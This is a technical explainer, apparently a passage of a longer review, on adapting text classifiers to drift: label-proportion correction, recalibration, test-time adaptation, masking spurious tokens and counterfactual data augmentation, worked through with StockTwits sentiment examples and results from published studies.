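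Choosing α is the harder problem. Shin and colleagues chose it for each task by comparing accuracy at eight values on validation data, which requires labels, although they call the method unsupervised. The best values were 1 for the conferences, 3 for the political parties and −2 for the news outlets. A negative value moves new texts back toward the training period. In further tests, positive values helped when only the label proportions had changed, and negative values helped when only the vocabulary had changed. An operator with no recent labels may not know which change is larger, and so may choose the wrong sign for α.

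Steering could help with changes in label proportions because it can move the cut-off between labels. Suppose the adjusted vector goes straight into an output layer that calculates a bullish score as twice the first number minus the second, with anything above zero marked bullish. The June post's score falls from 0.9 to 0.2, and every other post's score also falls by exactly 0.7 because v is the same for all of them. This only has the effect of raising the cut-off on the original scores from 0 to 0.7. The match is looser in T5, where Shin and colleagues also steer an earlier part of the network, but the two tasks with the larger average gains are the ones whose label proportions changed most.

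### Correcting the scores for new label proportions

If the label proportions are what changed, the operator can correct the classifier's scores directly. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, start from Bayes' theorem and multiply each label's probability by the ratio of its new share to its old share. They then rescale the results to add up to one:

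p_new(y|x) = r(y) × p_old(y|x) / Σ_k r(k) × p_old(k|x), where r(y) = p_new(y) / p_old(y)

Suppose 80% of the training posts were bullish, but 60% of the new ones are. The ratio of the new share to the training share is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 for bullish posts and 0.4/0.2 = 2 for bearish posts.

| Original bullish score | Bullish score × 0.75 | Bearish score × 2 | Corrected bullish score |
|---|---|---|---|
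| 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.10 | 0.88 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.47 |

The third post changes from bullish to bearish. The second shows why the formula makes sense. A post whose words favour neither label should get a score equal to the overall bullish share, which was 0.80 and is now 0.60. The adjustment has the same effect as raising the cut-off for marking a post bullish from 0.5 to about 0.73.

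#### Estimating the new proportions

The operator usually has to estimate the new proportions from unlabelled posts. Counting the classifier's labels gives a biased estimate, but the classifier's known error rates can correct it. Suppose the classifier marks 95% of bullish posts and 30% of bearish posts as bullish. If it marks 69% of the new posts as bullish, the true bullish share q satisfies 0.95q + 0.30(1 − q) = 0.69, so q = 0.60. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) prove in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* that such estimates converge on the true proportions even if the classifier is biased or inaccurate, as long as the equations have a unique solution. With two labels, this requires the two rates (here 95% and 30%) to differ.

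Saerens and colleagues proposed a second way to estimate the new proportions. The operator starts with the old proportions, corrects every post's score, takes the average corrected score as the new proportions, and repeats until they settle. They tested it on artificial data with a network trained on equal numbers of two classes. When one class made up only 10% of the test data, accuracy rose from 90.1% to 93.6%. It rose by 1.3 points at 30% and 0.6 points at 70%, and didn't change at 40% or 60%. A firm whose share of bullish posts moves by a few points a month should therefore expect little from this correction.

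The repeated method also needs a calibrated classifier, meaning that about 70% of the posts it scores at 0.70 are bullish. Esuli, Molinari and Sebastiani (2020) ran the method on a large text collection in *A Critical Reassessment of the Saerens-Latinne-Decaestecker Algorithm for Posterior Probability Adjustment*. They found that it improved the probabilities only when there were very few classes and the classifier was calibrated, and that otherwise it often made them worse. Bullish-or-bearish classification has only two classes, but neural networks are often overconfident and therefore not calibrated. Temperature scaling is a common remedy, but *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) shows on images that it can leave the average scores biased.

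In *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026) propose a newer method that relies less on exact probabilities. It first counts the labels of the posts on which the classifier is most confident. It then adds the other posts one at a time, from most to least confident, correcting each score with the label proportions so far. It beat the repeated method on two image datasets, but they did not test it on text.

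#### When the meaning of cues changes

All of these estimates assume pure label shift, in which the posts in each class read as they did before. The Tesla case breaks this assumption. Suppose the true bullish share stays at 80%, but complaints about Tesla raise the proportion of bearish posts marked bullish from 30% to 50%. The classifier now marks 0.95 × 0.80 + 0.50 × 0.20 = 86% of posts as bullish. An operator who still assumes the old error rate of 30% would estimate a true share of (0.86 − 0.30)/0.65 = 86%. The correction would add more bullish labels, although the classifier already assigned too many.

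The correction is designed to improve accuracy, not average F1. Even with the right proportions, average F1 may fall when the bullish share rises, because the formula then marks fewer posts as bearish.

### Recalibration

Recalibration adjusts the scores to match how often the classifier is right. It usually doesn't change the predicted labels. Temperature scaling, for example, divides the logarithm of the odds by a constant. With a constant of 2, a bullish score of 0.95 becomes 0.81, and no score crosses 0.5. Esuli and colleagues point out that a correct label counts as correct whether its probability is 0.51 or 0.99, so better probabilities need not mean fewer errors. Recalibration matters more if the firm acts only on confident predictions or uses the scores in the label-proportion formula.

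More flexible methods can move some scores across the cut-off, but they keep posts in the same order, apart from ties. Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, tested one on loans issued from 2010 to 2018, using a model trained on earlier loans. Every year they refitted the scores to the previous year's outcomes, which requires labels. The average calibration error fell from 0.035 to 0.026, but AUC stayed at 0.608, whereas retraining every year raised it to 0.661. Performance also varied more from year to year with yearly recalibration than with the unchanged model, possibly because each new fit followed short-term noise.

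With two labels, correcting for label proportions also keeps the posts in the same order by score. If a complaint about Tesla scores higher than a bullish post, neither method can label both correctly.

### Updating parameters on unlabelled data

Test-time adaptation changes the model's parameters using the new, unlabelled texts, so strictly speaking it is a form of retraining. It is easy to confuse with test-time augmentation because both are abbreviated TTA.

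Some methods both alter the input and update the model. Singh and Ortega (2022), in *Addressing Distribution Shift at Test Time in Pre-trained Language Models*, make altered copies of a comment, then update the model so that its average prediction over the copies becomes more confident. On CivilComments, averaging alone raised accuracy by 1.1 points, and the full method raised it by 2.9. The full method took 10 seconds per comment on a machine with four graphics processors. At that speed, one month of StockTwits posts would take about 32 hours. The update also risks strengthening errors, because it makes the model more confident without checking whether it is right. For example, if the model classifies every copy of a complaint about Tesla as bullish, the update makes it more confident in that mistake.

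*RLSbench* (Garg, Erickson and colleagues, 2023) compared 13 methods on 560 pairs of training and test data. The label proportions were varied, and the texts or images within each class also differed between training and test data. When the proportions changed severely, most adaptation methods did worse than an unadapted model. On the text data, the best approach overall was to leave the model unadapted and correct its scores for the estimated label proportions. This correction assumes that the texts within each class stay the same, but it can be useful even when that is only roughly true.

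Adaptation did much better in *Hitting a Moving Target* (Ren, Raghavan and Garg, 2026), which tested detectors of AI-written text on sentences from scientific abstracts and AI rewrites of them. A conventional detector trained on text from Llama 3.3 caught only 55% of the sentences written by another model, gpt-oss-120b. The paper's main alternative trains a new detector on labelled human sentences and an unlabelled batch from the period of use. The detector is trained to mark as much of the batch as possible as AI-written while still recognizing the known human sentences. Human sentences in the batch resemble the known ones, so they should still be marked as human. This detector did about as well as a conventional one trained on labelled text from the model being detected.

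Human writing also drifts, and a conventional detector trained on data from 2010 recognized 85.9% of human sentences from that year but only 73.4% of those from 2020. For this test, Ren and colleagues reversed their method, using labelled AI text and an unlabelled batch from each year. Recognition of human sentences barely changed, from 90.2% to 89.8%. But this version was worse at detecting AI text, and the researchers suggest that a detector may need labelled human writing to recognize both kinds of text well.

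Training one of these detectors takes only about 20 minutes on a single graphics processor. For a sentiment classifier, getting a reliable supply of examples from one class is harder. Ren and colleagues could generate new AI text whenever they needed it, and they knew its label. But bullish and bearish posts both change with the market, so last month's bullish posts may no longer represent this month's.

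## Masking spurious tokens

The most direct way to stop a classifier from relying on the word "Tesla" is to hide it, so that the classifier has to classify each post using the rest of its text. The hard part is choosing which words to hide, because the vocabulary contains tens of thousands. Wang and colleagues choose them in three steps, each of which shortens the list of candidates. They developed the method for moving a classifier between subjects, such as from kitchen products to films, and Guo and colleagues later adapted it to changes over time.

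### Finding the words

The method starts by measuring how important each token is to a trained BERT classifier. BERT computes the CLS vector, its summary of a text, partly from a weighted sum of the token vectors, and the attention scores are the weights. For each text, the researchers take every token's attention score in the final layer, averaged over the attention heads, and multiply it by the probability of the predicted label. If that label is negative, they make the result negative. They then average each token's results over all the texts, divide by the total for the vocabulary, and take the logarithm.

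Rare words can get high averages by accident, so the score includes a frequency penalty:

importance = log(average share of attention) − λ / log(1 + c)

Here c is the number of times the token appears, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 4, the penalty is 5.8 for a word that appears once, 1.7 for one that appears ten times, and 0.6 for one that appears 1,000 times. Wang and colleagues say the method is not very sensitive to λ, but the top-50 lists for λ = 4 and λ = 10 share only 56% of their words.

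The resulting list mixes genuine and spurious cues, because a classifier relies on both. To separate them, the researchers run the same classifier on a second dataset for the same task, rescale both sets of scores to run from 0 to 1, and subtract one from the other. For example, "great" matters in both film and restaurant reviews, but "Spielberg" matters only in film reviews, so its scores differ more. The words with the largest differences become candidates for masking.

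Some genuine words are also specific to one subject, such as "ambitious" for films or "delicious" for restaurants. The last step therefore measures the classifier's accuracy on the affected sentences before and after replacing each candidate with close synonyms. If the word is genuine, accuracy should barely change, and the word comes off the list. In one complaint about a container that let bread go stale, replacing "bread" with "loaf" changed the prediction from negative to positive, which suggests the classifier relied on "bread" itself.

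With invented numbers, the last two steps might go like this:

| Word | Importance, films | Importance, restaurants | Difference | Accuracy lost with synonyms | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| great | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.02 | Not tested | Kept |
| ambitious | 0.88 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 1 point | Kept |
| Spielberg | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 12 points | Masked |

The synonym step works less well for names, which have no true synonyms. In another of the paper's examples, the replacement for "iPhone" is "ipod", a different product.

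### How many of the words are spurious

Three paid annotators judged whether each word on the lists determined the sentiment of sentences containing it. The table gives the share of the top 50 words after each step that they judged spurious.

| Reviews | Importance only | After comparing datasets | After testing synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 2% | 4% | 32% |
| Restaurants | 18% | 30% | 56% |
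| Kitchen products | 78% | 100% | 100% |

Precision never falls from one step to the next, but the final lists differ greatly in quality. The kitchen list is mostly brands and utensils, such as "Cuisinart" and "Pyrex". For films, almost all the improvement comes from the synonym step, and 34 of the 50 words on the final list are still not confirmed as spurious. Masking that list automatically would therefore hide more genuine words than spurious ones.

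Wang and colleagues avoided this problem in their masking tests by hiding only words that the annotators had confirmed, so their results show how well masking works with a human-checked list.

### Masking in training, at inference, or both

**Masking tokens only at inference needs no retraining**, so an operator can add it to a deployed classifier and remove it if accuracy falls. The other two options require retraining the classifier.

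The researchers trained classifiers on one kind of review and tested them on another. The table gives accuracy.

| Trained on → tested on | No masking | Inference only | Training only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films → kitchen | 87.43 | 87.50 | 87.72 | 87.76 |
| Films → electronics | 84.30 | 83.96 | 84.13 | 83.74 |
| Kitchen → films | 71.45 | 71.56 | 72.82 | 72.82 |
| Kitchen → electronics | 98.22 | 98.07 | 98.60 | 98.62 |
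| Electronics → films | 73.05 | 72.94 | 74.08 | 74.08 |
| Electronics → kitchen | 98.79 | 98.77 | 98.79 | 98.80 |

Masking during training raised accuracy by about half a point on average, and by 1.4 points at best. Masking only at inference, which needs no retraining, had almost no effect. It helped in two of the six cases, by at most 0.11 points, and lowered average accuracy slightly.

A further test used kitchen reviews that contained the masked words. The original classifier was right on 99.15% of them. The classifier trained with masking corrected 24% of the original's errors, but its accuracy was also 99.15%, so it must have made about as many new errors as it fixed.

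Masking had a larger effect on a classifier that sorts biographies into surgeons and other physicians. The training data contained few female surgeons and few male physicians, which encouraged the classifier to rely on gender. The method was not given a list of gendered words, but its top 50 included 9 of the 12 that the researchers were looking for, such as "she" and "mr."

| Masking | Accuracy, men | Accuracy, women | Gap | Overall |
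|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.02 | 99.50 | 5.48 | 97.46 |
| Inference only | 92.28 | 96.36 | 4.08 | 94.84 |
| Training only | 93.26 | 92.40 | 0.86 | 92.66 |
| Both | 94.46 | 99.06 | 4.60 | 97.34 |

Masking the words only in training narrowed the gap, which Wang and colleagues present as a fairer result, but it did so by lowering accuracy for women by 7.1 points, and accuracy for men fell too. When they masked the words in both training and inference, accuracy recovered almost completely and most of the gap returned. Part of the loss from masking only in training may therefore have occurred because inputs at inference contained words that the classifier had never seen during fine-tuning. The gap that remains when the words are masked in both stages suggests that the biographies contain other signs of gender, such as first names.

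### The weakness of attention scores

An attention score measures how much weight a token's vector gets in the mixture, not how much the token affects the prediction. A heavily weighted token has little effect on the prediction if its vector is close to zero or points in a direction that barely changes the output layer's result.

*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) summarizes two experiments from 2019. Jain and Wallace found very different attention patterns that led to the same predictions. Serrano and Smith found that removing high-attention tokens often had little effect, while removing low-attention tokens sometimes caused large failures.

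More recent work supports these doubts. The masking method averages attention over heads, which Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) describe as unreliable in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*. They instead learn how much weight to give each head by removing tokens and measuring the effect. *Contribution Weights* (2026) combines attention with the size and direction of each token's vector. This measure predicted the effect of removing tokens better than attention alone in every comparison.

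Replacing attention doesn't necessarily give a better list, though. Wang and colleagues also tried integrated gradients, which estimate a token's influence by gradually changing the input from a blank text to the real one. The share of spurious words in the top 50 rose only from 32% to 34% for films and from 56% to 60% for restaurants. The later steps probably remove many of the mistakes that attention introduces, so attention is riskier in a version of the method without those steps.

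An operator can test any importance measure by planting a shortcut in the training data and checking whether the measure ranks it highest. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) did this with artificial word cues in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, and some of the most popular measures did poorly even on simple cues. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) proposes a measure designed to detect shortcuts. It first finds the attention heads that respond to them, then calculates how much each word contributes through those heads.

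### The StockTwits version

Guo and colleagues treat months as the datasets to compare, on the reasoning that a genuine word should be about equally important in every month. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Calculate each token's importance in every month from January 2014 to June 2015, ignoring tokens that appear fewer than ten times in a month.
2. Calculate the standard deviation of each token's importance across the months.
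3. Treat the 250 tokens with the largest standard deviations as spurious.
4. Mask them in the posts from July 2015 to December 2016, and train a new series of sequentially fine-tuned classifiers on the masked posts.

Masking these tokens lowered out-of-sample F1 for all three classifiers, by between 1.0 and 2.2 points.

The procedure as described has no synonym test or human check, so it could mask genuine words whose importance changes over time. For example, when companies publish quarterly results, investors write posts such as "huge beat, buying more", where "beat" indicates a bullish post. Between results, people use the word less often in this sense, and its importance to the classifier falls. The table shows invented importance scores for four months.

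| Word | January | February | March | April | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| beat | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.042 |
| Tesla | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.010 |
| bullish | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.007 |

The procedure would mask "beat" before "Tesla", and the classifier would lose a genuine cue in the months when it is most useful. The synonym test might have prevented this, since replacing "beat" with "exceeded expectations" should leave the prediction unchanged.

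The StockTwits version of the formula may also miss the most harmful spurious cues, because it leaves out the minus sign for negative predictions. Suppose "Tesla" has an attention score of 0.10 in both May and June, and the classifier predicts bullish with 90% probability in May and bearish with 90% probability in June. The original formula gives 0.09 in May and −0.09 in June, but the StockTwits version gives 0.09 in both months. The word therefore appears stable and remains unmasked, even though it has switched from bullish to bearish.

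Some of the 250 words may seem volatile only by chance, because an average over ten appearances is roughly ten times as noisy as one over 1,000. The cut-off at ten appearances guards against this much more crudely than the original penalty. Masking these uncommon words probably changes little, but they take places on the list that more important spurious cues could have filled.

It is unknown how many of the 250 words are truly spurious. The StockTwits procedure stops after the comparison between datasets. At that stage in the 2022 study, the share of selected words that were truly spurious ranged from 4% for films to 100% for kitchen products. The poor StockTwits result is therefore evidence against this way of choosing words, but weaker evidence about masking with a checked list.

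### Masking names at random

Masking did better on social media posts about disasters. In *Generalizing to Unseen Disaster Events*, Seeberger, Freisinger and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to sort these posts by the information they contain, such as damage to buildings or requests for help. They trained on earlier disasters and tested on later ones, so this is also a test of drift.

The researchers selected likely spurious cues by type, marking names of people and places, hashtags and numbers. For example, "#JakartaFlood" identifies one event and will not help with the next. In training, they masked each marked token with a probability of 80%, so the classifier still saw some names and nothing needed masking at inference.

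| Dataset | BERT | With random masking | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumAID | 68.59 | 69.08 | 70.71 |
| CrisisLex | 51.84 | 54.35 | 56.26 |
| TREC-IS | 50.43 | 52.65 | 54.12 |

These are F1 scores averaged over all classes and five runs. The full system also includes separate attention weights for each type of disaster and a second network that learns to predict the class from the marked tokens alone. The researchers discard this second network after training. The full system masks tokens with a probability of 50%, and leaving out the masking lowered its F1 by 0.2 to 0.8 points.

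Choosing words by type may explain much of the difference from StockTwits. A rule that hides only names, hashtags and numbers will rarely hide a word like "injured", however much that word's importance varies between events. Guo and colleagues did not test the StockTwits equivalent, which would be to mask company names and stock symbols at random during training. This would still require retraining, and masking numbers would need more care because a price target can be a genuine cue.

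### Better lists and softer masks

Chew, Lin and colleagues (2023) tried to improve how the words are chosen in *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis*. Their method needs no second dataset. It compares the words closest to a given word inside the model before and after fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, the neighbours of "movie" included "film" and "music". After fine-tuning on reviews in which "movie" appeared only with negative labels, they included "disappointing" and "flawed". On film reviews, annotators confirmed 53% of the top 50 words found this way, compared with 32% for the 2022 method, though the two studies used separate groups of annotators.

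Chew and colleagues also tested an alternative to masking that penalizes changes to the pretrained model's parameters during fine-tuning. It raised accuracy from 53.3% to 91.3% on ordinary reviews containing "movie" or "book", the two words with planted associations. A classifier trained on data without the planted associations reached 95.6%. However, the planted associations held in every training example, so the method may improve accuracy less when the associations are natural and weaker.

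Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, criticize the comparison across datasets because it assumes that a spurious pattern is missing from at least one of them. If annotators introduced the same bias into both datasets, the pattern will be important in both and be mistaken for a genuine one. To test whether the classifier depends on a pattern, they instead use a language model to remove it from texts while keeping their meaning, then measure how much the prediction changes.

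When judging whether one sentence follows from another, BERT relied on nine of ten candidate patterns and RoBERTa on six, so a masking list made for one classifier may not suit another. On film reviews, BERT relied on none of the 13 patterns that the researchers could test. Most of these patterns were ordinary sentiment words, which correlate with the labels because they express the sentiment. This test used one classifier and one training run, but the same check on the 250 StockTwits words might have shown which were worth masking.

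*DBR* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) limits the damage when the list of spurious tokens is wrong. In their example, masking the most influential words in "The movie I saw last night is so excellent" may hide "excellent". They keep the original text in training, add a masked copy, and penalize the model when its predictions for the two differ. In the "soft" version, the chance of masking depends on how confidently a separate model predicts the label from the suspected words alone.

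Soft masking outperformed fixed masking, which always masks, on all eight test sets. On HANS, a test designed to catch models that judge sentence pairs by shared words, accuracy was 62.4% for plain BERT, 67.4% with fixed masking and 68.6% with soft masking. On ordinary test data for the same task, accuracy stayed at 84.5% with soft masking and fell to 83.9% with fixed masking. But confidence doesn't fully separate genuine cues from spurious ones, because a bullish post can be easy to classify from "bullish" alone, and soft masking would then probably mask that word.

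### Removing a known cue at inference

Masking at inference had little effect in the 2022 transfer tests, but a more thorough version can have a large effect when the spurious cue is strong and the operator knows what it is. In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) use a second language model to rewrite each text without the cue, then give the new text to the unchanged classifier. In biographies, the second model replaces gendered pronouns with "they" and first names with initials, so the text still reads naturally.

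They fine-tuned six language models to tell attorneys from paralegals, using data in which 95% of the attorneys were men and 95% of the paralegals were women. The table gives the average AUC on the test biographies.

| Link between gender and occupation in the test data | Original text | Gender removed |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed | 0.271 | 0.919 |
| None | 0.747 | 0.920 |
| Same as in training | 0.988 | 0.922 |

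Removing the cue made performance almost independent of how the cue's relation to the label had changed. When the relation still held, removal lowered AUC by 0.066, because gender then helped predict the occupation. A firm that masked "Tesla" would likewise lose performance in every month in which the word still indicated the right label. The associations in StockTwits posts are much weaker than 95%, so both the gains and the losses would be smaller.

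The operator can also write one version of the text for each value of the cue and average the predictions, instead of removing the cue. With two genders, this worked about as well (0.913 when the link reversed), but it would be impractical with thousands of company names. Replacing each name with "the company" is simpler, though the rest of the post may still reveal which company it is. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) found that commercial models picked the right company from four candidates for 62% to 74% of news items with the names masked, compared with 28% for a guess based only on how much news each company gets. An open-weight model scored only 32%. But a classifier fine-tuned on thousands of posts about Tesla could learn to associate "Musk" or "Model S" with the bullish label, and masking the company's name would leave those cues in place.

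## Augmenting training data with counterfactual examples

Masking hides only the spurious cues on a predefined list, so any cue missing from the list, such as "Musk", stays in the text. Counterfactual augmentation starts from a list of genuine cues. Each edited copy changes those cues and reverses the label but keeps the remaining words, which can weaken even spurious cues that nobody has identified.

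### How the 2021 method works

Wang and Culotta automate both the search for genuine cues and the editing:

1. Train a first classifier on the original data and take the words with the largest coefficients as candidates. This gave about 200 candidates for each dataset.
2. For each candidate, take every text that contains it and delete the word. Compare what remains with texts that have the opposite label, after deleting a candidate word from each of those too. The similarity score comes from BERT's internal vectors.
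3. Keep the best match for each candidate. If its similarity is above 0.95, accept the word as a genuine cue.
4. Look up the word's antonyms, and keep those whose coefficient in the first classifier has the opposite sign. If there are none, try the antonyms of its synonyms.
5. In every training text with at least one genuine cue, replace all such cues with antonyms and reverse the label.
6. Train a new classifier on the original and generated texts together.

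The matching in steps 2 and 3 is a way to find natural experiments. For example, "This was an amazing book" and "This was a boring book" have opposite labels and are almost identical apart from one word (a similarity of 0.977), so that word probably determines the label.

In the complaint about the free book, step 5 replaces only "boring" and leaves "free" in place. After training on both versions, the coefficient of "free" moved from −1.41 to −0.919, so the word still counted as negative, but less strongly. Genuine cues gained weight, with "terrible" going from −1.283 to −2.336.

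"Free" keeps some of its weight partly because step 5 skips texts without a recognized genuine cue. Suppose 100 reviews contain "free", 80 of them negative. If the method can edit 48 of the negative reviews and 12 of the positive ones, it adds 48 positive reviews and 12 negative ones. The negative share falls from 80% to 57.5%. At this ratio of edits, it would reach 50% only if the method edited all 100.

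### Accuracy on original and edited reviews

Wang and Culotta tested the method on 1,707 long IMDB film reviews and on 10,000 sentences from Kindle book reviews. They scored each classifier twice, on original test reviews and on versions that people had edited as little as possible to reverse the sentiment. The table gives the accuracy of a logistic regression.

| Examples added to training | IMDB, original | IMDB, edited | Kindle, original | Kindle, edited |
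|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.6 | 61.5 | 88.8 | 51.4 |
| Generated, cues found automatically | 74.2 | 74.4 | 86.6 | 62.4 |
| Generated, cues picked by people from the candidates | 76.0 | 81.8 | 88.2 | 66.2 |
| Generated, cues picked by people from all words | 77.3 | 85.7 | 75.2 | 72.0 |
| Written by people | 81.8 | 86.9 | – | – |

On the IMDB reviews, the automatic method raised accuracy by 12.9 points on edited reviews and lowered it by 7.4 on original ones. Wang and Culotta attribute the loss to the classifier relying less on spurious cues, which still predict the label in the original test data. But the examples written by people also reduce reliance on spurious cues, and they did not lower accuracy on the original reviews. This suggests that the quality of the generated examples is a large part of the problem.

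Long reviews are especially easy to edit badly. If a negative review runs to several paragraphs and the method recognizes only "boring", the generated version still contains complaints about the plot, the acting and the length, but is labeled positive. When the researchers split the IMDB reviews into single sentences, the loss on original data shrank to 2.6 points, close to the 2.2 points on Kindle sentences.

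The automatic method looks worse in two further experiments. With an LSTM in place of logistic regression, it lost 12.0 points on the original IMDB reviews and gained only 3.7 on the edited ones. The researchers also cut the enlarged training set back to its original size to check whether the benefit came only from having more examples. They describe the changes as minor, under 4 points, but accuracy on the original IMDB reviews fell from 74.2% to 64.8%.

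Neither test set resembles the data a firm facing drift would see next month. The edited reviews reverse every label but keep almost all the spurious cues, which makes them a far harsher test than an ordinary month's data. A rough comparison treats new data as a mix of the two sets. On long IMDB reviews, the automatic method would improve overall accuracy only if more than 36% of new texts behaved like the edited ones. On Kindle sentences, the threshold is 17%.

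### The StockTwits version

Guo and colleagues kept the outline of the method but changed the settings. As with masking, they chose the words from the first eighteen months of posts. They then trained a new series of classifiers on the altered data from the other eighteen months and tested them on unaltered posts.

| | IMDB reviews | StockTwits posts |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates ranked by | Coefficient | Attention score |
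| Number of candidates | 198 or 231 | 1,000 |
| Similarity threshold | 0.95 | 0.99957 |
| Words accepted as genuine | 32 | 434 |
| Accepted words that annotators confirmed | 84% | Not reported |

About 15% of the IMDB candidates passed their threshold, compared with 43% for StockTwits, even though the StockTwits threshold looks much stricter. The scores may not be comparable, since they depend on how each study computes its vectors. The rule also keeps only the best match, and a near-perfect match is easier to find in a larger collection of shorter texts. Annotators who went through the entire IMDB vocabulary found fewer than 300 genuine cues, so the list of 434 words from 1,000 StockTwits candidates probably includes many that are not genuine cues.

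The matching rule can fail on short posts. Suppose one user tags "Tesla earnings tomorrow" as bullish and another tags "Earnings tomorrow" as bearish. Deleting "Tesla" from the first post leaves the second, so the rule accepts "Tesla" as a genuine cue at any threshold. But the labels differ because the two users expect different things, and neither post gives a reason.

Accepting "Tesla" into the list does little harm if the dictionary has no antonym for it. An ordinary word that has one, such as "morning", is a bigger risk. If the list contains "morning" but not "buying", the method turns the post "Buying in the morning" into "Buying in the evening" and labels it bearish. This teaches the classifier that "buying" doesn't indicate sentiment.

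Even with a perfect list, the method would mislabel some examples, because it replaces every genuine cue in a text. "The bears will lose" is a bullish post. Replacing both "bears" and "lose" gives "The bulls will win", which is just as bullish but gets a bearish label.

#### Reversed labels change the class mix

The IMDB training set was almost exactly half positive, so adding examples with reversed labels left the class proportions about the same. StockTwits posts are mostly bullish, so the same step adds mostly bearish examples. Guo and colleagues do not discuss this effect, but it follows from the arithmetic. If 800 of 1,000 posts are bullish and the method can edit half of each class, it adds 400 bearish posts and 100 bullish ones, for a total of 900 bullish and 600 bearish. The bullish share in training drops from 80% to 60%, while the posts the classifier has to label are still 80%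 bullish.

The augmented classifier will therefore tend to mark too many posts as bearish. An operator could correct the scores with the label-proportion formula of Saerens and colleagues, which here would raise a bullish score of 0.40 to 0.64. But the formula relies on generated bearish posts reading like real ones, and many will not.

Augmentation lowered out-of-sample F1 on StockTwits by 2.7 to 3.4 points. Badly edited posts are a likelier cause than the changed class mix, which probably explains little of the drop. When Guo and colleagues balanced the classes by repeating real bearish posts, the out-of-sample F1 of the sequentially fine-tuned models changed by between −0.3 and +0.8 points.

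### Would more ordinary examples do as well?

Augmentation enlarges the training set, so a fair test compares an augmented set with an ordinary set of the same size. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, did this for natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They compared RoBERTa trained on 1,700 ordinary examples and 6,600 human edits of them with RoBERTa trained on 8,300 ordinary examples.

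On sentence pairs from other sources, the two versions did about equally well. Both beat a model trained on the 1,700 ordinary examples alone, so the edits helped, but no more than additional ordinary examples would have. Because small edits repeat most of the original wording, the set with edits also contained fewer distinct four-word sequences, 42,500 compared with 60,200 in the ordinary set.

How much this matters depends on what labels cost. Huang and colleagues see no clear value in paying for edits if a worker could write a new example in about the same time. There is even less reason to edit on StockTwits, where labels are free. A hospital that pays for each label might reasonably prefer automatic edits if they were good enough.

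### Edits can hide genuine cues

Augmentation reduces the classifier's reliance on "free" by making the word appear under both labels. It does the same to any genuine cue that the editor leaves unchanged. For example, if the method replaces only "weak" in the bearish post "Weak quarter, and I am getting out", the result is "Strong quarter, and I am getting out", labelled bullish. "Getting out" now appears once under each label, so the classifier learns to disregard it.

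Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, prove for a simple linear model that edits covering too few of the genuine cues can make a classifier perform worse than it would with no augmentation. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Unlock the Potential of Counterfactually-Augmented Data in Out-Of-Distribution Generalization*, call this effect myopia and describe it with three groups of weights: e for the genuine cues that the editor changes, u for the genuine cues left unchanged, and r for spurious cues.

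- An ideal classifier uses e and u.
- A classifier trained on the original data uses e, u and r.
- A classifier trained on augmented data uses only e.

They measure how close each of the last two comes to the ideal by the cosine of the angle between their weights, which is 1 for a perfect match:

original data: 1 / √(1 + r² / (e² + u²))

augmented data: 1 / √(1 + u² / e²)

Suppose the edited cues have a strength of 2 and the spurious cues a strength of 1. Augmentation then raises the match from 0.90 to 0.97 if the unedited genuine cues have a strength of 0.5, but lowers it from 0.91 to 0.89 if their strength is 1. Whether augmentation helps therefore depends on how much of the genuine evidence the edits cover. Sentiment should be easier than inference because it has fewer kinds of genuine cue.

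Joshi and He also tested the idea on real edits, sorted by type, with 1,400 training examples in each run. A model trained on edits that insert words scored 79.3% on test pairs of the same type, compared with 74.9% for a model trained on ordinary examples. On pairs that differ by a negation, it scored 55.0%, compared with 69.3% for the model trained on ordinary examples. Mixing more types of edit into a training set of fixed size raised accuracy on data from other sources. Replacing words with antonyms is a single type of edit, so the automatic method is particularly at risk of doing poorly on other types.

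In the same study's inference task, edits beat ordinary examples only when there were fewer than about 2,000 examples. StockTwits supplies about 8,000 training posts a month, so edits may offer no advantage there, although the threshold could be different for sentiment. Replacing ordinary examples with edited ones also barely changed BERT's accuracy (59.7% to 60.2%) and lowered that of RoBERTa, the stronger pretrained model, from 73.8% to 70.0%.

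**Edits can also strengthen a spurious cue.** Workers asked to turn one label into another often make the same kind of edit, such as adding "not" to create a contradiction. As a result, "not" appeared with contradiction even more often in the edited data than in the original. On test pairs that contain a negation word but no contradiction, accuracy fell from 63.3% to 55.7%. Huang and colleagues found the same weakness when they added the irrelevant phrase "and false is not true" to test sentences. An editor who made every bullish StockTwits post bearish by adding "not" would create a similar shortcut.

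### Replies to the objections

Fan and colleagues agree that training on counterfactual examples makes models myopic, but argue that better training can recover much of the information that the edits hide. They add two penalties. The first treats original and edited examples as separate environments and discourages the model from using features that work in only one of them. This helps preserve the unedited cues, because the original data still contain them in their natural relation to the labels. The second penalizes differences between each text and its edited version in the parts of their internal vectors that do not affect the label.

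Sentiment classifiers were trained on a small set of IMDB reviews and tested on reviews from three other sources. The table gives average accuracy.

| Training data | BERT | BERT with penalties | RoBERTa | RoBERTa with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
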